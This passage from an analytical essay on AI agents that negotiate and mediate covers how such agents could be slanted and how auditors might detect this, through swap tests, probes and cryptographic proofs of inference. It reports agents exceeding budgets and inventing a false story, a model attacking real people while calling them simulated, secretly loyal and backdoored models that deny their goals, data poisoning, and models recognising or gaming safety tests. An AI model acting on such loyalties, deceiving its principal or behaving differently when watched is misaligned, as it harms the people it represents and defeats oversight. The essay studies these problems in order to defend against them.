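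Other agents broke the limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3%. In their supply-chain experiments, Liang and Xu likewise found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left a party worse off than no deal.

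Some errors arise because nobody told the agent an obvious fact. In Project Deal, one agent judged its principal's taste well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, because it did not know he had it. Another agent invented a story about having just moved house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. A false statement like this could cause trouble in a commercial negotiation if the other side relied on it.

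A longer briefing should reduce such mistakes, but it also gives the agent more to leak. An agent that knows why its principal needs the machine by March can judge which delivery terms matter, but it can also reveal that the principal is desperate. The principal could instead ask the agent to check with them before signing, which Project Deal did not allow. That check would have caught the snowboard mistake, but it would not have caught a price of 128.

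Training can produce a delegate that puts too much weight on reaching a deal. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. In the first, the models imitated examples of good bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. In the second, they practised against a stronger model and received rewards for their results. They then closed more deals but lost some of their gains. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a harmful acceptance.

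A developer could make this mistake innocently. But a developer that earned a commission on every completed sale would have little reason to correct it, and the badly trained agent would gradually come to serve the developer's interests.

### When one company supplies both agents

A single developer may soon represent both sides of many deals. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* shows businesses how to build agents that run on the company's models. Anthropic is also testing a personal agent, Claude Duet, with some paying subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic favours either group, and other developers also sell to both businesses and consumers. But a developer in this position could decide which party has the more skilled agent, while each party believes it has its own representative.

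The developer could openly profit by selling upgrades to both sides. Suppose the machine is worth 100 to the seller and 140 to the buyer, and two standard agents would settle on 120, so each side gains 20. The developer charges 6 for a premium agent, which moves the price by 8 in its principal's favour. If only the seller upgrades, the price is 128, and the seller gains 28 − 6 = 22. The buyer gains only 12, so the buyer also upgrades. The price returns to 120, and each side is left with 20 − 6 = 14.

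Each party does better by paying for the premium agent, whether or not the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had paid. The developer collects 12 of the 40 that the sale was worth. This assumes that the premium agent only wins a larger share for its principal. A better agent may also find useful trade-offs, in which case the parties get some benefit from the fees.

Secretly giving one side a better agent would be slant. A merchant that sold 100,000 items a year at prices like those in Project Deal would receive about $245,000 more if its customers' agents ran on Haiku instead of Opus. The merchant might reward the developer with a larger contract, and the developer would save money because small models are cheaper to run. The developer could also excuse the choice by pointing out that companies often send simple tasks to cheaper models. Project Deal shows that people can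 fail to notice that their agent runs on a weaker model, although Anthropic told the participants afterwards.

Using the same model for both sides would not ensure that both are represented well. *PieArena* tested the effect of adding software that kept track of what each side seemed to want and planned the next move. It had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with several issues, and scored the total gain that the pair created. Pairs of business-school students averaged 0.874.

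| Model on both sides | Total gain without the extra software | Total gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The software helped the weaker negotiators most. A developer could therefore give two customers the same model but favour one by adding such software only to that customer's agent. The developer could also give that agent more time to reason or better market data.

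### Whether copies of one model treat each other fairly

Even when both sides use the same model, they may not divide the gains equally. Ríos and colleagues had copies of the same model play buyer and seller while they varied the surplus from 10 to 90. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the seller did better when the surplus was below about 50, and the buyer did better above that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seller did better until the surplus reached about 65. The seller always spoke first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of selling from the effect of speaking first.

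A company that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to negotiate for both the buyer and the seller in many small sales might therefore favour sellers without intending to. If most of its revenue came from sellers, it would have little incentive to investigate.

Copies of a model might also recognise each other and become more generous. In Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela let her agent buy something for itself for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, saying they were a gift for Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude" and was ready to deal at once. One joking exchange over $3 isn't evidence of a general habit, but if an agent did give discounts to other copies, the seller it represented would earn less because of a loyalty they hadn't asked for.

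Researchers already have some tools for studying this. Zhu, Cui and colleagues model the expected difference between two agents' shares of the surplus as

*g*(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + *γx* + *φ*)

where *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ⱼ are the two models' bargaining skills, *γx* is the effect of speaking first, *φ* is the advantage of a particular role in a particular scenario, and *g* is an S-shaped function. When two copies meet, their skills cancel out, and any consistent difference between their shares must come from the order of speaking or the role. The formula has no term for copies that treat each other differently from other opponents. Researchers could add one and estimate it from a tournament like the Yale one, in which every model faced both its own copies and its rivals.

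Such a tournament would measure a model's general habits, not whether its developer favours particular customers. Testing for favouritism requires changing the customer while keeping the case the same, which none of these studies did. Project Deal's random assignment and Project Swap's reruns come closest, but both depended on Anthropic controlling every agent in the market, and a customer cannot rerun a sale with the other side's agent.

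A customer also can't learn much from personal experience. Anthropic needed 782 deals to estimate price gaps of about $2.50 with reasonable confidence, while the average participant in the real market took part in about five deals.

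## Testing an intermediary for slant

An auditor can learn more than a customer by setting up comparisons, but the possible comparisons depend on the auditor's access. An auditor with only a recording can check the translation. An auditor who can run the system can repeat a negotiation with one detail changed. With the developer's cooperation, they can also search the training data and the model's internal workings.

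### Checking a translation

Back-translation is the check that takes the least effort. The auditor takes what the listener heard, translates it back into the speaker's language, and compares the result with the original. In the machine sale, the seller says, "I could not easily go below 125 at this stage." If the Korean version translates back as "I cannot go below 125 at this stage", either the interpreter or the back-translator made the sentence firmer, and a bilingual person can find out which.

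Back-translation misses an error that both translators make. Suppose the same model translates in both directions and treats a Korean phrase for "cannot" as the equivalent of "could not easily". It will translate "could not easily" into that phrase, then translate the phrase back into "could not easily". The two English sentences match, but the buyer heard a flat refusal. Back-translation into English can also hide changes in politeness, because English has no equivalent of Korean speech levels.

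Using a second interpreter avoids having to translate the speech back into the original language. The second interpreter translates the original speech without seeing the first one's version, and the auditor compares the two versions in the listener's language. This can reveal a change in politeness, but only if the two interpreters are independent. Suppose each distorts one sentence in 20. If their distortions are unrelated, both will distort the same sentence about once in 400. If half of each one's distortions come from a common cause, such as the same training data, both will distort the same sentence about once in 40, and in those cases the two versions will usually agree. Products with different brand names may also run on the same model.

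Two faithful interpreters will often choose different words, so the auditor has to check which side the differences help. Suppose 40 sentences differ in ways that could affect the bargaining, and the first interpreter's version is better for the seller in 30 of them. If each difference were equally likely to help either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 450. The auditor could then conclude that the two interpreters lean differently, but would still need a bilingual person to judge which was faithful.

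Automatic quality scores are a poor way to choose which sentences to examine. Haznitrama and Oh checked the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that standard metrics scored in the bottom quarter. Between 62% and 70% of these still met at least 90% of the checklist criteria, so an auditor who followed up every low score would spend most of the time on good translations. The metric scores also matched the checklist results less closely as the interpreters became more capable. Earlier research has found that language models used as judges tend to favor their own output, so a model is not an independent check on its own translations.

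### The swap test

An auditor who can run the intermediary can use a swap test, which repeats a negotiation with the parties' names, roles or languages exchanged to see whether the outcome changes. To find out whether a mediator favours company A over company B, the auditor would:

1. Write a case in which the seller's limit is 100 and the buyer's is 140, and script what each party tells the mediator.
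2. Run the case many times with A as the seller and B as the buyer. Each run needs a fresh session, because a language model can propose different prices for the same case.
3. Exchange the two names everywhere, including in the documents, and run the case the same number of times again. Alternating the two versions prevents an update to the model from affecting only one of them.
4. Convert each price into the seller's share of the surplus. A price of 128 gives the seller 28 out of 40, or 70%.
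5. Compare the average shares in the two sets of runs.

If the average price is 128 in both sets, the mediator favours sellers. If it is 128 when A sells and 112 when B sells, the mediator favours A, which gets 70% of the surplus either way. In general, if the seller's average share is *s*ₐ when A sells and *s*ᵦ when B sells, the lean towards A is (*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)/2 and the lean towards sellers is (*s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ)/2 − 1/2.

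Company names can convey relevant information. If A is known for low production costs, a mediator might reasonably propose a lower price when A sells. Invented names avoid this problem but would not trigger a loyalty to a real company. The auditor can instead use real names and state the production costs in the case file, so that the names add no relevant information.

The auditor also needs to test the mediation service itself. A party can often rent the underlying model, but testing the model alone would miss an instruction from the operator to favour repeat customers. To detect such an instruction, the party would have to submit invented disputes to the service and hope that the operator did not notice.

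For a delegate, the auditor can hold the principal's instructions and the other side's behaviour constant. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives each agent a briefing with private facts and limits, then pairs it with a scripted type of counterparty with a set opening move. Three judge models agreed in all 60 conversations on whether the agent had harmed its principal, but the researchers had picked conversations with clear answers. A price of 128 is not clearly harmful in any single conversation, so a test for slanted prices needs many more runs.

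### How many runs a swap test needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the shift, *δ*, and on how much outcomes vary by chance, measured by their standard deviation, *σ*. Each of the two sets, or arms, needs about

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

negotiations. With *n* runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true shift must equal about 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.80² × (*σ*/*δ*)², which is the formula above.

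The table assumes that outcomes vary by 20% of the surplus, or 8 in the machine sale.

| Shift between the arms, as a share of the surplus | Change in the machine's price | Negotiations needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 4 | 63 |
| 5% | 2 | 250 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 1,570 |
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 157,000 |

A crude slant is therefore easy to find, but detecting a 2% shift takes 3,140 negotiations in total. An auditor with direct access to the system could manage that many. An outsider who submitted that many invented disputes to Adri would pay about $939,000 at its base price of $299 per dispute.

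A rare slant is much harder to detect. If the mediator shifts the price by 2% of the surplus in only one deal in ten, the average shift is 0.2%, and the auditor needs about a hundred times as many negotiations. Anyone who plants a slant therefore has a good reason to limit it to a small share of deals. An auditor who knew which deals activated the slant could test only those, and 1,570 negotiations per arm would again be enough.

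Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If the auditor uses many different cases, much of the variation in outcomes may come from the cases themselves. Running each case both ways and comparing the results within each pair removes that variation. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough to detect a 2% shift. Pairing does not remove the variation from the model answering the same case differently each time.

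A claim that a mediator passed a test for slant means little unless it includes the smallest shift the test could reliably detect. With 63 runs per arm, an auditor would usually miss a 2% shift.

### A treaty negotiated once

A treaty provides only one outcome. Suppose the machine sale also happened only once, and a neutral mediator would on average produce a price of 120 with a standard deviation of 8. Chance would still be a good explanation for a price of 128, because about 16% of neutral mediations would produce a price at least that high. Adding other treaties to the sample would not help much, since they involve different countries, subjects and perhaps models.

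The parties could replay the talks in simulation, with the same mediator and AI agents in place of the delegations. Thousands of replays could show whether the mediator tends to favour one country given this file and these instructions. They could also show whether a clause it proposed in the real talks is unusual. If the mediator almost never proposes that clause in the replays, the negotiators would have reason to ask for an explanation before signing.

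A replay cannot establish why the mediator made a proposal in the real talks. Simulated delegations may concede at different points from real diplomats, and the file will lack whatever the diplomats said in private. Swapping the countries' names can also make the scenario implausible. A swapped version of the Wuchale talks would have Ethiopia claiming a protectorate over Italy, and a capable model would be unlikely to mistake that for a real negotiation.

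The UK government's AI Security Institute faced a similar problem when it replayed a real incident. In one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the replays the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

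For a treaty, slant in a replay is a good reason to distrust the mediator, but a replay without slant is weaker evidence in its favour because the mediator might behave differently when the stakes are real.

### Questioning a model about its loyalties

Auditors can also try to make a model reveal whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in May, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by training three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to secretly favour one politician. The model encouraged users to act, even violently, when they expressed extreme views and acting on those views would benefit the politician. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The 60,237 training conversations included counterexamples in which the model refused, either because the user showed no extreme views or because a different politician would benefit.

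The loyalty activated in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, at all three sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

The researchers then audited the models with five "static" black-box methods, which use fixed prompts and need no access to the model's internals. They asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of a private planning note, had it continue plain text, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. They gave the auditors different amounts of information.

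| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty benefits | 17% |

Each rate is based on only 30 replies, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But all five methods scored zero at the first three levels on all seven trained versions of the model, which is much stronger evidence that the methods fail.

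Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, also failed to separate loyal models from ordinary ones at those three levels. When given both the beneficiary and the trigger, it elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. However, it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with an untrained copy of the smallest model, so an auditor without that comparison could easily have mistaken an ordinary model for a loyal one.

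Lamerton and Roger solved this problem with a kind of swap test. In an audit of the middle-sized model, they used the static methods and replaced the politician's name with four others. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of replies about the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% of replies about the others. The test worked only because the auditors already knew what to look for.

A slanted mediator could be harder to catch than these models, because a judge can recognise encouragement to commit violence from a single reply but can't recognise a slanted price that way. However, a loyalty that affects negotiations must show up in the terms, which a swap test measures without relying on the model's own account of its loyalties.

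In an earlier benchmark, *AuditBench*, more varied prompting uncovered hidden behaviours more often. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

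One of the behaviours closely resembles slant: some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but on two of the models the investigator identified it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs using a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the models treated people from different companies. A mediator that favours one manufacturer might reveal its bias in the same way.

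All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark does not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The investigator's success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and given stronger training against confessing.

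### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, into ordinary ones at three concentrations. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how worrying they were from 1 to 5.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
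| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even the last row is encouraging, because a developer needs to find only one poisoned conversation to start an investigation. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of relevant conversations at these concentrations, so diluting the data had not disabled it.

The method would probably work less well against a planted slant in negotiations. A mediator proposing 128 instead of 120 is less conspicuous than a conversation that encourages terrorism. Small samples can also miss rare poisoned conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor (a fixed response to a fixed trigger) in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also warn that attackers may be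 able to pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

A flexible loyalty may need more training data than a simple backdoor, which would make it easier for defenders to find by searching that data. In the same study, a backdoor triggered by one fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. But the parties to a negotiation normally have no access to the training data, so they can't search it.

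### Looking inside the model

An auditor with full access can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *AuditBench*, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time.

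In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported in *Telling FIBS* that they had used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect when the model says something it believes to be false. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. Their transcripts had the same structure, so nobody could have identified the lie from the text alone. The best probe flagged 94% of the false denials and only 3% of the honest ones. Another team had previously found probes ineffective in this setting.

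An auditor could ask a mediator whether it was trying to help the seller and run the probe on its answer. This has two weaknesses:

- The auditor has to ask about the right beneficiary, so a list of suspects is still necessary.
- The model has to represent its loyalty as a goal. A mediator that has merely learned to write higher prices when a certain name appears might deny any favouritism without showing signs of lying.

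A probe for false statements also cannot show whether the proposals themselves are slanted, because an offer of 128 with an accurate explanation contains no false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect statements that are misleading but true.

An activation oracle could in principle answer broader questions. It is a copy of a model, trained further to read another model's activations and describe them in words. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an oracle raised their investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16 on a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that current oracles make things up, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that they describe the activations faithfully. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. If it named the seller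 as the party a mediator was serving, it might only have picked up the seller's name from the case file.

### Short lists of suspects and rival models

Auditors of a particular negotiation may be able to guess who would want to slant it. In a dispute over a mining concession, the candidates might be two governments, several mining companies, and the AI system's developer and operator, perhaps 20 in all. An auditor could test each one against controls, as Lamerton and Roger did with the politicians.

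The number of possible triggers is a bigger problem. With 20 candidates and 50 possible triggers, there are 1,000 combinations to test. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations per combination, so this test would need 20,000, plus the controls. They consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. With 20 runs per arm, the auditor could reliably detect only shifts of about 18% of the surplus or more, which is 7 in the machine sale. If the auditor used the 5% level for each of 1,000 tests, about 50 would give false alarms even if the mediator were neutral.

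The list may also leave out the real beneficiary, for example a trading company that would buy the mine's output. Auditors need to choose controls carefully too. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without counterexamples, its loyalty spread to some politicians who resembled the intended one. An auditor who used only those politicians as controls would have underestimated the loyalty.

The parties can also compare models from rival companies, since a loyalty planted by an employee of one developer should not appear in a competitor's model. They could give the same file to three companies' models, run each many times, and investigate if two averaged about 120 and the third 128. The experiments on sponsored flights suggest that the comparison could also expose commercial slant, since the models differed widely in how often they recommended the sponsor.

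Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because developers train on much of the same public text. Text planted there by an outsider might affect several models, and all of them may share an accidental bias towards sellers or English speakers. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems in other companies' models similar to those of Mythos 5.

Models can also disagree without being slanted, because one may follow Nash's idea of a fair split and another Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each additional company that receives the file could leak or exploit both sides' secrets. For a treaty between states, the choice of companies would be contentious, since three American models might share a bias that matters to the other side.

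### When a model suspects a test

A test is useful only if the intermediary behaves as it would in a real negotiation, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of AISI's test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

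A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its own automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

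Other evidence on the effect is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for substantially improved their results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

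A newer model may respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which the model could cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on this work and tested a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing. The added line also hinted at what the test measured. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's.

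Switching to a model from another country would not avoid the problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

A swap test could need far more negotiations if the mediator sometimes suspects a test. In the worst case, the mediator would be slanted only when it did not suspect one. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the slant would appear in only 4%, and the average shift would be a twenty-fifth as large. The auditor would then need 625 times as many negotiations, or about 980,000 per arm to detect a 2% shift. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the possibility makes a clean result hard to interpret when a model usually suspects a test.

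Swap tests have an advantage over questioning because they give the mediator little sign that favouritism is being tested. Each run can look like an ordinary negotiation, and only the auditor sees both versions. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding that it is a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also describes a way to look for suspicion that a model does not express. The researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and reverse the order of the two words to cancel any preference for the last one mentioned.

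Real cases offer a better test than staged ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests and adversarial audits with monitoring of models in use. A mediation provider could go further by hiding the parties' names from its mediator in a random half of its cases. If a large client did better when the mediator could see its name, the name would be the likely cause. The documents might still identify the client, and the sample would be small. With 300 cases a year and outcomes with a standard deviation of 20% of the surplus, the provider could reliably detect only shifts of about 6.5% of the surplus or more, or 2.60 in the machine sale. Real disputes probably vary more, so smaller clients could be favoured or harmed for years before the difference became clear.

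## Proving which model ran and what it was told

An auditor might run 3,140 negotiations, find no slant of 2% or more, and approve a mediator. That result means little to the parties if the provider handles their case with a different model, or with a system prompt the auditor never saw. The parties need evidence about the run that produced their proposal.

The parties cannot tell from a proposal which model wrote it or what that model was told. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider can keep the same product name while substituting a smaller model, compressing the model, cutting off part of the input, replacing the hidden prompt or sending a cached answer. If this happens only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the text. Most of these changes save money and need not be meant to favor one side, but a smaller model may lean differently from the one the auditor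 tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service or an attacker, rather than the provider, may make the switch. A signed statement from the provider is weak evidence because, as Song points out, it comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### A mediation in a sealed environment

In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the memory, so the machine owner's other software cannot read or alter what is inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, signed evidence of which code and model are running. It identifies them by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files. With this technology, the machine sale could go as follows:

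1. The buyer, the seller and the provider agree on a model, the software around it, the system prompt and the permitted form of the output. Each party computes the hashes of these files.
2. The provider loads the files into the environment, and each party sends it a fresh random number. The hardware signs the hashes and the numbers with a secret key that the provider cannot read.
3. Each party checks the attestation.
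4. The parties send their limits of 100 and 140 in encrypted form. The provider's server passes them on, but only the environment can decrypt them.
5. The model proposes 120. The environment releases the proposal with a second attestation, which ties it to the model, the system prompt and the inputs.
6. The environment deletes everything else.

To pass the check in step 3, the signature must trace back to the chip maker, the hashes must match the agreed ones, and the random number must be the party's own (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). Without the random number, the provider could replay an old attestation while running something else.

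The parties, or an auditor they trust, must also read the system prompt. If the provider publishes only its hash, the attestation proves that the prompt has not changed, but the prompt could still contain a line that favours repeat customers.

A hash can also reveal a secret that has few possible values, such as a price limit. The buyer could hash every whole number up to 1,000 and see which result matches the hash of the seller's input. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random string to the limit before sending it.

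### What deletion protects

Deleting the inputs would stop the provider from using them in a later negotiation. It could also allow deals that would otherwise fail. Suppose a seller wants to sell the design for a better machine. The buyer will not pay without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows that a sale becomes possible if the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless they buy it. An AI delegate in a sealed environment could make that commitment, although a person cannot.

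Deletion does not protect a reservation value in the same way. If the seller's delegate reveals inside the environment that it would accept 100, the buyer's delegate can offer 101 and close the deal. The seller then loses most of the surplus, even if the environment deletes everything afterwards.

Deletion also destroys evidence. A buyer who suspects that a price of 128 was slanted would want an auditor to rerun the case, which requires the seller's input. Each party could keep a copy of what it sent, and the auditor could use the hashes in the attestation to check whether the copy was genuine. But the seller has a reason to withhold its copy if the price was slanted in its favour.

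### From the 2025 proposal to a working system

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable model as a trusted third party. The parties would agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. In the machine sale, the inputs might be two whole numbers and the only permitted answers "deal" and "no deal", which would reveal much less than a proposed price. Unlike older cryptographic methods, a language model could handle questions that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as whether two companies' needs are compatible.

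The model must be good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long out of date, to check whether the colouring of small graphs obeyed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing code to perform the check. A mediator could likewise use ordinary code for the arithmetic and the language model for reading and drafting.

Duddu and He built a working version in September (*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, 2026). They ran three open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an Nvidia H100 and an Intel server. The models answered questions about one party's private document, found what several parties' private collections had in common, and searched a private database.

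A sealed environment stops the operator from reading the inputs, but the model can still reveal one party's secrets when another party asks for them. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to resist such requests and added a separate model that checks each answer for leaks and rewrites it if necessary. In the document task, hostile questions extracted secrets from the original models in 59% to 100% of cases. With both safeguards, the rate fell to 1% to 3%.

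| Operation in the document task | Time or overhead |
|---|---|
| Hashing the model, once at startup | About a minute |
| Producing an answer | 1.9 to 3.2 seconds |
| Checking the answer for leaks | 8.6 seconds |
| Rewriting an answer that leaks | 29.4 seconds |
| Hashing and attesting each run | 0.07% to 0.13% |

Attestation added between 0.02% and 0.18% overhead across all three tasks. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks in which the sealed environment added less than 7%. Proving what ran therefore adds little delay, and most of the total delay comes from the leak check.

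None of the tasks was a negotiation. The secrets were names, places, dates and contact details that an automatic detector had found, so the leak rates do not measure how well the system would protect a price limit. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Duddu and He expect larger models to work, but they used only models that would fit on one graphics processor. The rewriting step, like Adri's "refine" function, needs its own test for slant.

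### Proofs that do not rely on the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer first publishes a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Each reply then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof relies on mathematics, so people can believe it without trusting a chip maker.

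These proofs have quickly become more practical. An older system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In April, Bicakci still considered the method too expensive for models with tens of billions. By November, two systems had handled models of that size or larger:

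- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics processor. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents.
- FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic collaborators, proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Solberg gives its speed as about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Song puts the overhead at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

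Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes the model. With Sable, the altered 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An auditor should run the swap test on the altered version, because that is the version the proof covers.

The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they check. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that repeated proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable is mainly suitable for open-weight models.

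Song's design, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the original model's computation to save work, and it commits the provider to its hidden prompt. However, the default settings do not guarantee detection if a provider replaces just under half of the tokens in every response. The design may still deter a provider from secretly using a cheaper model throughout, but changing a price from 120 to 128 takes only a token or two, and Song says the design does not protect against such small changes.

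Statistical proofs, which check a few random paths through the model's computation, have a similar gap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes such a proof that takes milliseconds to produce. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that this approach protects strongly against a substituted model, but protecting against a provider that fabricates its records is still an open research problem.

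Even a complete proof does not hide the parties' secrets from the provider, which needs the inputs to run the model. Secure multi-party computation can hide them by having several computers jointly perform a calculation on inputs that none of them can read, revealing only the result. But Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 200-token proposal would take about 17 hours. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of such methods to communication between the computers.

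| Method | Who can read the inputs | What the parties must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Nobody outside the environment | The chip maker and the hardware's defences | Less than 7%, plus up to 0.18% for attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider | Cryptography | 41 to 93 times the ordinary computation |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody | Cryptography, and often that the computers' owners do not collude | About five minutes per token for a small model |

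Secure computation is much faster for a simple comparison. The buyer and seller could use it to learn whether the buyer's maximum of 140 is at least the seller's minimum of 100 without disclosing either figure, and use a language model only if a sale is possible. For drafting a proposal, a trusted execution environment is currently the only one of the three methods that is practical and hides the inputs from the provider.

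### Agents that only believe they are safe

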